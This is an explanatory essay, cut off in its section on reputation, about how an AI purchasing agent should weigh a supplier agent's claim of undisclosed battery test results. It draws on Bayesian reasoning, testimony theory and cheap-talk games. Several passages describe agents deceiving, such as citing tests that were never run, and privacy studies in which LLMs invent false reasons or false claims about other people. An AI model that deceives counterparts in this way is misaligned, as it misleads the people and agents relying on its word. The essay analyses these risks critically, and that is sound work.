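# How AI agents should weigh claims whose evidence cannot be disclosed

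## What it means to claim evidence one cannot show

In a claim of undisclosed evidence, a speaker says that something is true and that they have evidence for it but cannot show it. Governments make such claims when they cite secret intelligence, and journalists when they cite an unnamed source. AI agents acting for companies or people can make them to one another. Suppose a battery supplier and a buyer each use an agent to handle a sale. The supplier's agent (the speaker) tells the buyer's agent (the listener) that confidential tests show that a batch of batteries meets the safety standard, but that it cannot share the results. The buyer's agent must decide how far to believe this and whether to place the order.

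An agent here is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, that can act as well as write. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model calls a tool, such as a parts database or a payment system, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until the job is done.

European law will soon put battery buyers in much the same position. From 18 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for new battery rules starting February 2027* (2026), batteries for electric vehicles, among others, will need a digital passport. Annex XIII of the battery regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of its laws, sets out who may read each part of the passport. Anyone may read the manufacturer's declaration that the battery conforms to the rules.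 Only the European Commission, market surveillance authorities and "notified bodies", the organisations that assess whether products comply, may read the results of the test reports that prove it. The buyer can't see the evidence but knows that these bodies can, whereas the supplier's agent in the example offers nobody who can see its evidence. Another annex is stricter about used batteries. Outside some repair and refurbishment arrangements, a holder who ships them and maintains that they are not waste must have test records to support the claim. Without those records, the law counts the load as waste.

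### Three assertions in one message

The supplier makes three claims: the batch meets the standard, there are test results that show this, and the supplier cannot disclose those results. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

An agent can tell the truth about what evidence it has and about that evidence being confidential, and still reach a false conclusion. For example, an agent might claim that a batch of batteries is good, based on a laboratory report covered by a nondisclosure agreement. The laboratory tested twenty cells from the beginning of the production run and all twenty passed, but a fault on the line then spoiled the rest.

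The supplier may also be citing tests that were never run. It has a standing agreement that makes all its laboratory results confidential, but nobody sent this batch to the laboratory. The factory is good and the batteries are fine, so the buyer never learns that the supplier invented the tests. If the buyer keeps a record of which suppliers turned out to be right, it will list this one as reliable.

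Finally, the supplier may have a report showing that the batch is good and be free to send it, but choose not to. Perhaps the cells passed by a thin margin and the supplier fears the buyer would ask for a discount. The agent might cite Annex XIII as its reason, but the annex governs who may read the reports through the passport and does not obviously stop a manufacturer from sending a customer a copy.

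Evidence for one assertion may barely support the others. A buyer who obtains the nondisclosure agreement learns that the confidentiality is real, but almost nothing about whether a report exists. If the laboratory confirms that it issued a report, the buyer still does not know the result. The buyer ultimately wants working batteries, and the existence of the tests matters as a reason to expect them. The obstacle to disclosure matters because it would explain why an honest supplier is not sending the report.

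The assertion about tests is also the vaguest of the three. "Tests show" does not specify which version of the standard the laboratory applied, how many cells it tested, or how many times it ran the test. A supplier that failed four times and passed on the fifth attempt still has a passing result.

### Reasons to withhold, honest and otherwise

An honest supplier can have several reasons to withhold a report. Its contract with the laboratory may forbid sharing it. The report may contain other people's data, such as logs showing where drivers went if the tests used cars on the road. It may also be dangerous to release, since someone could use a precise record of what makes a cell catch fire to start one. And some evidence loses its value once somebody has seen it. If the report explains that the cells pass because of an unusual electrolyte, a buyer can take the recipe to a cheaper factory.

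Such commercial worries are common in the industry. EUROBAT (2026), a battery industry body, responded to the draft EU rules on passport access by asking for a framework "protective of commercially sensitive information", with access only for those with a clear and verified need. A similar concern applies to software for agents. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a communication standard that treats each agent as opaque, so two agents can work together without revealing their memory, their internal logic or how their tools work. IBM counts this as a benefit because it helps protect private data and intellectual property.

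An agent that is bargaining can have a self-interested but honest reason to withhold evidence. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies how to train agents to protect the person or company they act for, the principal. The counterpart in the study is an opponent who "actively probes for information exploitable against the principal". A supplier's agent with this training would keep quiet about the supplier's unsold stock and lowest acceptable price, and probably about a test report that revealed either, and it could do so without saying anything false.

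The dishonest reasons for not showing a report are that there is none, that it shows the batch failed, that it belongs to a different batch, or that it is the one pass among many failures. In each case, the speaker can say "The results are confidential" exactly as an honest speaker would, which makes the dishonesty hard to detect.

### Why honest agents leave out their grounds

Much current work on privacy for agents aims to make them routinely say they have evidence they cannot show. If honest agents do this routinely, a listener cannot treat the wording itself as a warning. This work draws on the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. For example, a diagnosis may pass from a patient to a doctor but not to an employer. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026)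 simulated conversations in which one LLM held private information and another wanted it. The holders gave it to rightful recipients who needed it, but also to people with no right to it. Designers respond to such leaks by limiting what the agent sends.

The most explicit version is Minimum-Necessary Communication, a protocol that Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, illustrate with a scheduling task. One agent knows when a user is free and why the user is busy the rest of the time. A coordinating agent has to fix a meeting, and for that it needs one feasible slot. Taking out words like "medical" does not solve the problem, since the pattern of busy hours may itself give the reason away. The protocol therefore attaches a contract to each disclosure. The contract fixes the purpose (scheduling a meeting), the recipient (the coordinator), the permitted fields (whether a slot is feasible,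 and which slot), how long the information stays valid, where it may go next, and whether anyone may store it. The application then draws up a finite list of possible messages, running from the full explanation down to a single time, and picks one by the rule

d* = the d in D with the lowest R(d), subject to valid(d) = 1 and need(d) = 1,

where D is the list, R(d) is the estimated risk that message d exposes something private, "valid" means that d respects the contract, and "need" means that d is enough for the recipient to do its job. The coordinator gets a slot, or a receipt that the task is complete. It does not get the reason.

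Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on 200 simulated coordination scenarios with each of three small models. When agents shared freely, the most successful of five attackers guessed the private fact 32.6 percentage points more accurately by reading the internal messages than from the public result alone. The basic form of the protocol reduced that gain to 3.5 points, and the agents completed 57% of their tasks, compared with 37% when they shared freely. These models have seven or eight billion parameters and are far weaker than current leading ones, so the success rates are a poor guide to how today's agents would perform.

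For the battery buyer, the important word in this definition is "need". A message is sufficient if the recipient can complete its declared operation with it, even if the recipient could not tell a true message from a false one. Leaving out that check is reasonable in scheduling, where the agents are on the same side and soon discover a wrong slot. In a sale, the buyer's operation is to decide whether the batch is good enough to pay for, and "the batch passed" suffices only if the buyer already trusts the sender. Xu and colleagues' second benchmark is closer to this situation, with 400 cases that call for evidence derived from private facts. Free sharing completed 86.5% of these tasks and exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of them. The basic protocol, which withholds the grounds for a claim, cut exposure to 4.2%, but completion dropped to 68.4%. Adding a broker that both sides could rely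 on recovered most of that loss. The broker does the private computation itself and returns only an authorised receipt or a failure code, which brought completion back to 80.4% with exposure at 1.6%.

Other, simpler designs also encourage agents to withhold evidence. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a test of privacy among agents that serve different people, includes an instruction to replace "Sarah can't hike because she has chemo on Tuesday" with "This weekend would work better for Sarah". The instruction ends with "When in doubt, share less." In *PiSAs* (2026), another benchmark, private notes about illness or quarrels at work reach the scheduler only as constraints, such as that meetings with a certain person should not use a certain room. *AgentCrypt* (2025) lists it as a failure when an agent turns down a time "due to a meeting with Dr. Smith", because the explanation leaks the principal's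 calendar. An agent that follows such rules gives its conclusion without the evidence, and may well not explain why it is withholding the evidence.

### When the excuse is false and the rest is true

Some privacy methods go further and supply a false reason. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs write replies for users with something private to protect. The test covered 792 scenarios, with a simulated recipient asking two rounds of follow-up questions. The models either wrote without protection, left the private matter out, described it truthfully but vaguely, or replaced it with a plausible invention. For example, an agent using invention to ask a manager for time off would write that the user was attending a professional training session. Invention scored highest, at 0.764 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines privacy with usefulness. Leaving the matter out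 scored 0.730, no protection 0.694, and truthful vagueness 0.664.

The naturalness ratings are more troubling for a listener. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on whether the sender seemed to be hiding or making up something, with higher scores for replies that raised less suspicion. Invented reasons scored 4.35, close to the 4.40 for unprotected replies, while truthful vagueness scored 3.41. This ranking may not hold in other settings, since the recipient had no instructions to look out for deception and the choice of method explained only 1% of the variation in the combined score. The study also didn't test open refusal, the case that matters most here, because its prompt for omission ruled out phrases such as "that's confidential".

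Xiao and colleagues deny that this is deception. They argue that the user is managing what others learn about the user's own life, and that the recipient still gets everything needed to act. They exclude medical, legal and safety-critical settings. Their defence is somewhat persuasive for the manager and the day off, but it fits their own worked example badly. In that example, somebody asks a partner about a colleague, James Peterson, who leaked confidential files, and the agent replies that it was really a Michael Torres, who left a memo in a printer tray. The reply is a false statement about other people, and it talks the listener out of a correct belief.

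Battery safety would fall outside the limits that Xiao and colleagues set, but an agent in the habit of inventing harmless reasons may still invent one during a sale. It might say that the laboratory's contract prevents disclosure when the real obstacle is a customer's privacy, even though it has described the tests and the batch accurately. A buyer who discovers the false excuse should trust the agent less, but the excuse does not show that the agent lied about the batteries.

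### What the listener has to go on

A human buyer could visit the factory or remember how the last order went. The buyer's agent has only general knowledge from its training and the text in its context window, the limited amount a language model can take in at one time. It can consider earlier dealings with the supplier only if that text includes a note about them. A tool may add outside information, such as an entry in a public register. But if the supplier's agent adds that "an independent laboratory has verified this", that statement is part of the supplier's claim and cannot serve as a check on it. A signed report that the buyer could authenticate would be verifiable evidence, which a speaker can withhold but not fake. A bare message about a report is closer to cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Language models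 are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to, whatever the evidence.

The speaker's view may be nearly as narrow. Anthropic describes systems in which a lead agent hands work to sub-agents, each of which may read tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and return a summary of one or two thousand. It also recommends clearing old tool results from long conversations to save space. The supplier's agent may therefore never have seen the laboratory report, or may no longer have it, and be working from a line that reads "passed". Its company holds the evidence, if anyone does. When the agent says "I cannot share the results", it could mean that it has no results to share. That would not be a lie, but the buyer would likely think the agent had the results and was withholding them.

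To put a value on a message like this, the listener needs a little probability theory. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident one is that something is true. The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, tells the listener how to revise the odds on receiving new information:

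new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the supplier's agent would send this message if the batch were good, divided by the probability that it would send it if the batch were bad. Suppose the buyer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the batch is good, and thinks 60% of suppliers with a good batch would send such a message and 40% of those with a bad one would. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds to 6 to 1 and the probability from 80% to about 86%. If suppliers with bad batches would send it just as often as those with good ones, the ratio is 1 and the buyer should stay at 80%, however detailed the message is.

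## How far such a claim should shift a belief

If the buyer's agent concludes that it can be 99% sure of this batch because laboratory tests are right 99% of the time, it is using evidence it never received. It knows only that the supplier's agent claimed to have test results, so it needs the likelihood ratio of the claim, not the tests.

Tyler Burge and John McDowell have defended the "inheritance view", on which a hearer who is right to believe a speaker takes over the speaker's own evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an example against it. Detective Dell has excellent evidence that Steph alone stole the curry from a restaurant, and Detective Doris has excellent evidence that Seth alone stole it. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You have good reason to believe this, but someone with both detectives' evidence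 would not, because together it points to two different people. So your reason must be that two detectives said so, rather than the evidence they hold.

### A model with truthful and untruthful suppliers

Suppose that a share h of suppliers' agents are truthful. They claim to have test results only when the batch is good and they really hold the results, and a truthful supplier with a good batch holds them with probability r. The other agents always claim to have results, because the words cost them nothing. Then

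probability of the claim if the batch is good = hr + (1 − h)

probability of the claim if the batch is bad = 1 − h

likelihood ratio = (hr + 1 − h) / (1 − h) = 1 + hr/(1 − h).

A buyer that knows its supplier less well than in the earlier example might start with a belief of only 0.4 that the batch is good, or odds of 2 to 3. If 80% of suppliers are truthful and half of the truthful ones with good batches have results, the ratio is 1 + 0.4/0.2 = 3. The odds then rise to 2 to 1, and the belief to 0.67.

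The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 suppliers, 400 of whom have good batches. Of the 800 truthful suppliers, 320 have good batches, and the 160 of those who hold results make the claim. All 200 untruthful suppliers also make it, 80 with good batches and 120 with bad ones. So 240 of the 360 claims, or about 0.67, come from suppliers with good batches. If only half of suppliers are truthful, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the belief rises only to 0.50.

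Since r cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − h), which is 5 when 80% of suppliers are truthful and 2 when half are. The claim could therefore raise a belief of 0.4 to at most 0.77 in the first population and 0.57 in the second. A ratio of 100 would require at least 99% of suppliers to be truthful. The formula does not include the quality of the alleged tests. Changing the claim from "a test" to "tests at three laboratories, with chemical analysis" does not raise the ratio if an untruthful agent can make the more detailed claim just as easily.

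DNA evidence has the same kind of ceiling. Juries usually hear how likely it is that a random person's DNA would match the sample from the crime scene, and the figure may be one in a billion. But the jury knows only that a laboratory reported a match, and laboratories sometimes report matches by mistake. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, give the likelihood ratio as

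1 / (m + f(1 − m)),

where m is the probability of a coincidental match and f is the probability that the laboratory reports a match between samples that do not match. Commentators whom they cite put f between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, a one-in-a-billion match has a ratio of only about 1,000. If the police found the suspect by searching a database, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the report brings the odds to roughly even.

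The supplier model is a variant of one that Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003. In their version, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one says yes with some fixed probability a, whatever the facts. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) describe that version in *Formal models of source reliability* and set a at one half. With that value, and everything else as in the example, the supplier's claim would have a ratio of 5 instead of 3. Setting a at 1, as here, is more cautious and seems right when the speaker wants a sale and can choose its words.

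### What the claim does to trust in the speaker

A claim should also change the buyer's opinion of the supplier. Before the message, the buyer thought it 80% likely that this supplier was truthful. But only 160 of the 360 suppliers who make the claim are truthful, so that figure should drop to 44%. It drops because untruthful suppliers always make the claim, while truthful ones make it only when they honestly can. The buyer therefore trusts the supplier less, even though the claim has made the buyer more confident in the batteries.

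In the supplier's case, 20% of all suppliers are untruthful, but 56% of those claiming undisclosed results are. These two percentages are easy to confuse. Thompson and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake in court, where people take the rate at which a laboratory reports false matches to be the probability that this match is false.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, too, an unlikely claim lowers trust in its source. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported the model as a description of how people revise their trust. But under this model, a listener who starts out wrongly convinced that the batch is bad will lose trust in a speaker who correctly says it is good. Merdes and colleagues simulated this model and a rival by Erik Olsson, which also allows for sources that systematically lie, and concluded that neither solves the problem of building justified trust from a source's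 own reports. The buyer therefore needs some other basis for its estimate of h.

### Believing the claim without acting on it

Suppose the buyer will gain 10 if it orders a good batch and lose 30 if it orders a bad one, in thousands of euros. If its belief in the batch is p, ordering is worthwhile when 10p is greater than 30(1 − p), which means when

p > 30/(10 + 30) = 0.75.

At a belief of 0.67, the buyer thinks the batch is probably good but should still decline, because an order would lose €3,300 on average. To raise its belief from 0.4 to 0.75, the buyer needs a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If r is one half, that requires 87.5% of suppliers to be truthful. Even if every truthful supplier with a good batch held test results, about 78% of suppliers would have to be truthful. Below that share, no claim of undisclosed evidence can justify the order.

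The threshold depends on the decision, not the claim. A buyer who could gain 3 or lose 5 on a trial order needs a belief of only 0.625 to place it, so the same message would justify that order. A buyer whose belief was already 0.8, like the one in the earlier example, would place the full order without any claim about tests. The message is useful to the buyer only if it moves their belief across a threshold and so changes their decision.

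### Several speakers, one hidden source

Now suppose three agents tell the buyer that tests show the batch is good, and each claim has a ratio of 3. If the claims are independent, the ratios multiply to 27, the odds rise from 2:3 to 18:1, and the belief reaches 0.95. But if two of the agents are distributors repeating what the supplier told them, the buyer has heard only one claim, so the ratio is 3 and the belief should stay at 0.67. A buyer who multiplies anyway will expect to make about €7,900 on an order that loses €3,300 on average.

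"Independent" has a precise meaning here. Once we fix whether the batch is good or bad, hearing one claim must not change the probability of hearing the others. When that fails, the product needs a correction. Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, state the rule in logarithms, and without them it reads

combined ratio = ratio of A × ratio of B × dependence factor.

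The dependence factor measures how much more strongly A and B go together if the batch is good than if it is bad. It is 1 for independent claims. For a claim and its exact copy, each with a ratio of 3, it is 1/3, so the copy adds no evidence.

Sharing a source does not always weaken the case, however. Suppose three agents each say they have read the same passing laboratory report, and whether each is truthful is independent of the others. If the batch is bad and no passing report exists, all three will make the claim only if all three are untruthful, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008. If the batch is good, they will all make it whenever the report exists and occasionally when it does not, for a total probability of 0.504. The ratio of these probabilities is 63, higher than for three separate sources, because three readers are a good check on whether the report is real.

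Additional readers of the laboratory's report do not test whether it is correct. If the laboratory passes 5% of bad batches, the ratio drops from 63 to just under 9, and adding more readers could never raise it above 10. So the buyer should find out which mistakes the speakers would have in common. If the supplier is dishonest, three distributors who rely on its word could all be misled, whereas the only errors that three readers of the report would share are the laboratory's.

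Merdes and colleagues note that Olsson's model treats repeated reports as independent, even when they come from the same source, to simplify the computation. An agent built this way would wrongly grow more confident each time a source repeated its claim.

### Whether evidence of evidence is evidence

The model concerns one kind of message. A more general question is whether learning that somebody has evidence for a conclusion gives you evidence for it too. The philosopher Richard Feldman thought it does. Writing in 2007 about religious disagreement, he considered a theist and an atheist who may each have a private insight that they cannot convey. He held that neither can ignore the other's insight, because "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P" (quoted in Tal and Comesaña, *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*).

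One fact can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson 2011) shows this with a pack of cards. John knows which card someone has drawn, and you learn only that it is black. This doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, so it also doubles the probability that John knows it is the ace of spades. That knowledge would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But the probability of an ace is unchanged, since 4/52 equals 2/26.

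Feldman had by then moved to a weaker principle. If you have evidence that someone else has evidence for a conclusion, you have *some* evidence for that conclusion, though it may be a different piece. Fitelson argued that the card case defeats this as well. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, replied that nothing could defeat it. Anything you have learned, E, implies "E or p" for any conclusion p you are unsure of, and "E or p" raises the probability of p. The principle is therefore always true but uninformative, so they call Feldman's victory Pyrrhic.

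In their longer paper, Tal and Comesaña propose a more useful principle, that evidence of the existence of evidence for p supports p unless it also defeats that support. For example, learning that "there is evidence for p, but p is false" would defeat it. The card example does not refute this principle. Learning that the card is black makes one particular piece of evidence more likely, but it also rules out the red aces, so it does not make it more likely that *some* conclusive evidence for an ace exists. Moretti's *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence* (2016) argues that this principle is also false. McCutcheon's *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña* rejects Moretti's objection but offers another.

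The buyer doesn't need a universal principle, because the likelihood ratio directly compares how probable the message is under each possibility. But the counterexamples point to a practical danger. If the buyer learns that the supplier had the batch tested forty times, it becomes more likely that the supplier has a passing result to cite. So many tests also suggest that many of the earlier runs failed, so the buyer may have less reason to trust the batteries even though a passing result is more likely to exist.

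*Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* (Roche 2014) shows that the results' support for a good batch carries through to the claim if the claim does not make a good batch less likely once we know whether the results exist. The supplier model meets this condition because it assumes that untruthful suppliers have good batches as often as anyone else. In practice, firms that lie about testing may also make worse batteries. Suppose all 400 good batches belong to truthful suppliers, only a fifth of which hold results. Then 80 claims come with good batches and 200 with bad ones, so hearing the claim should *lower* the buyer's belief that the batch is good from 0.40 to 0.29.

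According to Eder and Brössel, you should simply adopt another person's degree of belief if they have all of your evidence and more, all of that evidence is true, and you both reason from evidence in the same way. A buyer's agent has little reason to assume any of this about an agent that is trying to sell it something.

### When a speaker's word is enough

Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about what justifies a listener's trust. Reductionism, which goes back at least to David Hume, holds that the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. The opposing view, which goes back to Thomas Reid, holds that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main problems with each. Reductionism seems to rule out small children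 learning from their parents, or a traveller believing a stranger's directions to a hotel. Reid's view seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger we know nothing about. Jennifer Lackey and others have proposed a compromise: the listener needs only modest reasons, provided that the speaker is in fact reliable.

In the model's terms, the two sides disagree about what value of h a listener may assume before it has a track record to go on. They differ less over the battery sale than over the hotel, because the supplier gains a sale, whereas the stranger gains nothing by sending the traveller the wrong way. Reid's followers could reasonably count the supplier's interest as a reason for doubt, and then they too would want some positive grounds for trust. The next section covers the incentives that can keep a speaker truthful.

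In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume also gives a rule for deciding when testimony is strong enough. The listener should compare the probability that the witness is deceiving or deceived with the probability that the event happened, and "always reject the greater miracle". This rule works well for a yes-or-no medical test for a rare disease. If wrong results are more common than the disease, a positive result will usually be wrong.

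But Millican (2025) explains in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that the rule fails for lotteries. Suppose a newspaper prints the correct winning number 99% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and you see your number in print. The newspaper is far more likely to make an error than you are to win, so Hume's rule would have you disbelieve the report, yet you should be 99% confident that you have won. This is because the newspaper could print many different wrong numbers, and very few of its errors would produce yours. Millican therefore compares the probability of a true report of this particular event with that of a false report of the same event.

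That correction explains why detail can make an honest witness more believable. It doesn't help the supplier much, because the newspaper's errors are random, while an untruthful supplier picks the falsehood that will sell the batch and can easily add a laboratory's name and a test date. As Millican says of miracles, no general formula can replace investigating how likely a false report of that kind would be.

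### What the listener cannot check

Timothy Durham's trial shows that a reported result can hide an error. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted him of raping a child, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The prosecution had a DNA test that appeared to match him. According to Thompson and colleagues, the laboratory had failed to separate the rapist's DNA fully from the victim's and then read the mixture as one person's profile, which happened to look like Durham's. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997. Anyone who heard only "the DNA matches" had no way to find the mistake. The Philadelphia police laboratory made a simpler mistake. It switched a defendant's reference sample with a victim's and reported the defendant as a possible source of stains that were really the victim's blood.

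A battery report could go wrong in the same ways. Someone may have labelled the cells with the wrong batch number or read a sensor fault as a pass. With the report, the buyer could compare serial numbers, check the raw temperatures, and notice omissions such as failed runs or the low-temperature test. The supplier's agent may be truthful but unaware of these flaws, so raising h does not remove the problem.

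Hidden evidence may also have an innocent or sinister explanation that the speaker has not considered. Eder and Brössel imagine a detective, Melina, who has strong evidence against a suspect, Lefty. A colleague tells her that he and the chief of police have found evidence against another man, Righty. Melina knows that the chief is having a secret affair with Lefty. She would expect evidence against Righty to turn up if Lefty were guilty and the chief were protecting him, so she does not change her mind. She can reason this way because she knows where the evidence came from. A buyer who hears only that "tests show the batch is safe" cannot tell whether, for example, the supplier chose which cells went to the laboratory.

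A listener who trusts the speaker's facts may still want to draw its own conclusions. Eder and Brössel point out that patients often know more than their doctors about an injury, such as where an ankle hurts and how it bent. But doctors rarely adopt the patient's diagnosis; they ask for the details and apply their own training. The buyer's agent might likewise accept that the supplier has a report but doubt that the supplier's agent has read it correctly.

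The model gives a rough estimate of what secrecy costs. The estimate assumes that a real report would settle the question and that untruthful suppliers would have nothing to show. A buyer who could read the reports would order from the 160 truthful suppliers among the 360 who make the claim, and gain €10,000 from each. Without access to the reports, the buyer stays at 0.67 and orders from nobody. Secrecy therefore costs the buyer about €4,400 per claim on average, and 160 truthful suppliers each lose a sale.

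## When statements without proof can be believed

The calculations so far took the share of truthful suppliers, h, as given and didn't explain why any supplier would be truthful. Suppose none is, and every agent says whatever serves it best. Then h is zero, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the buyer should ignore it. But talk between self-interested agents can still be informative, because sometimes the true statement is the one that serves the speaker best.

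In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a company, Rayco, with one demanding job and one easy job to fill. Only the applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco wants to match the job to her ability. Sally wants the same match if high ability would leave her bored in the easy job and low ability would leave her overwhelmed in the demanding one. She therefore tells the truth, and Rayco can believe her even though she could lie just as easily and Rayco cannot check. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will then say her ability is high in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her answer.

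The battery supplier is in the second position, since it wants the order whether or not the batch is good. Many speakers fall between the two positions.

### How much survives a partial conflict

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests partly agree. Suppose a maintenance contractor's agent has inspected a large battery installation and knows how worn it is, a number t between 0 (new) and 1 (worn out), with every value equally likely beforehand. The agent sends a free message to the owner's agent, which then buys an amount of maintenance, a. The owner does best when a equals t and loses (a − t)² otherwise. The contractor has a limited number of crews, so it wants to sell only a little more than the owner needs. It does best when a equals t + b and loses (a − t − b)² otherwise. Both sides know b, the contractor's bias.

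The contractor cannot credibly report the exact wear. If the owner believed each figure, the contractor would add b to it. If the owner then subtracted b, the contractor would add 2b, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise messages. If the owner distinguishes only a few broad ones, such as "light", "moderate" and "heavy" wear, reporting the next one up may exaggerate the wear by more than the contractor wants.

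Such messages divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. An owner who learns only that the wear lies in a certain interval buys the amount at its midpoint. At the cut between two intervals, the contractor must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred amount, t + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, reduces this condition to a rule for finding the cuts:

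next cut = 2 × this cut − previous cut + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, the number of distinguishable messages can be at most the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 when N is 3 and 1.2 when N is 4, so the contractor can make at most three distinct statements. The first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the others have lengths 5/15 and 8/15, so the cuts are at 2/15 and 7/15.

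| Message | True wear | Maintenance the owner buys |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Heavy | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A contractor that has found wear of 0.10 would like to sell 0.15. If it truthfully reports "light", it sells 0.07, which is 0.08 less than it wants. Reporting "moderate" would sell 0.30, which is 0.15 more than it wants, so the contractor does better by telling the truth. The messages are most precise at the low end, where the contractor is speaking against its own interest. When all three messages are in use, the owner's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.016. The contractor benefits too, because its average loss equals the owner's plus a constant, b².

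Two messages are possible only when b is less than 1/4. Otherwise only one message is left, and it carries no more information than silence. Crawford and Sobel showed that the equilibria of a broader class of such games also take this interval form. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrects incorrect statements in the proof, and the theorem stands.

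Another equilibrium, called babbling, always exists, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker has no reason to choose its words with care. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when two parties share a language and have no motive to mislead each other. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A buyer's agent could do the same.

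### A seller who wants the same answer whatever the truth

If the buyer placed an order whenever a battery supplier said "confidential tests show that the batch is good", every supplier would say so, whether or not its batch was good. Hearing the claim would therefore leave the buyer's belief that the batch is good at 0.4, which is too low to justify an order. The same would be true of any other statement that led the buyer to order.

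A buyer can sometimes believe a seller's unproven statement when the seller has more than one thing to sell. Wolitzky presents an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and so is the value of keeping the money. If the seller says nothing, it makes a sale half the time. If it truthfully says which good is better, the buyer expects that good to be worth 2/3 and buys it two-thirds of the time. The seller earns the same from either sale, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

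A buyer might therefore believe a supplier's claim that batch 7 is better than batch 9, but ignore its claim that batch 7 is good. This credibility is fragile because, as Wolitzky notes, a small preference of the seller's own could determine what it says. If the supplier earns slightly more on batch 9, or wants to clear it from the warehouse, it will recommend batch 9.

### When lying has a cost

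*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies cases between free talk and the opposite extreme, where speakers can withhold evidence but never lie. It adds a loss from lying to the contractor's problem. A speaker whose true value is t but who claims x loses k(x − t)², so the loss grows disproportionately with the size of the lie. The loss could come from random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying records, or an aversion to lying, which training might supply in an AI agent.

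Any positive k lets some information through in cases where free talk only barely fails. Claims now convey nothing only when b is at least k + 1/4, instead of 1/4. Suppose b is 1/2, twice the level at which free talk stops working, and k is also 1/2. Solving Kartik's equations for these values gives a cutoff at a wear of about 0.16. Contractors that find less wear than this make a different claim for each level of wear, so the owner can work out the exact wear. All the others claim the maximum of 1, and the owner learns only that the wear is above the cutoff.

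Even the contractors that reveal the truth exaggerate. One that finds wear of 0.11 claims 0.50. The owner expects this and correctly reads 0.50 as 0.11, so the lie misleads nobody, though the contractor is still penalized for it. If a scrupulous contractor reported 0.11, the owner would take the wear to be less than 0.01. An agent trained to be literally honest could be misread in the same way in a market where other agents inflate their claims, unless the listener knows that this agent does not.

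As k grows, the claims approach the truth and the group at the top shrinks. The group never disappears, because each contractor has to claim more than the one below it, and eventually no higher claim is possible.

In this example the owner sees through the exaggeration, so a contractor could lie without deceiving anyone. Eilat and Neeman (2023) apply the penalty to deceiving the listener rather than to saying something false. They reason that a listener who did not believe the speaker was not deceived. True statements can also deceive. A supplier's agent that truthfully reports one pass but omits four failures would be penalized under a rule against deception, but not under a rule against false statements.

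### Reputation, and names that are cheap to replace

A speaker that hopes to deal with the same listener again has a reputation to lose. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, which can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. Sobel's theory also describes when an agent benefits from exploiting the reputation it has built.

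Honesty pays when a lie would lose the supplier more in future profits than it gains now. Suppose a supplier earns €5,000 on an average honest order, and the buyer returns after each order with probability d. Lying about a bad batch gains the supplier €20,000 once. If the buyer always finds out and never returns, the liar gives up expected future profits of €5,000 × d/(1 − d), which exceeds €20,000 only if d is above 0.8. If the buyer finds out just 30% of the time, d must be above 0.93.

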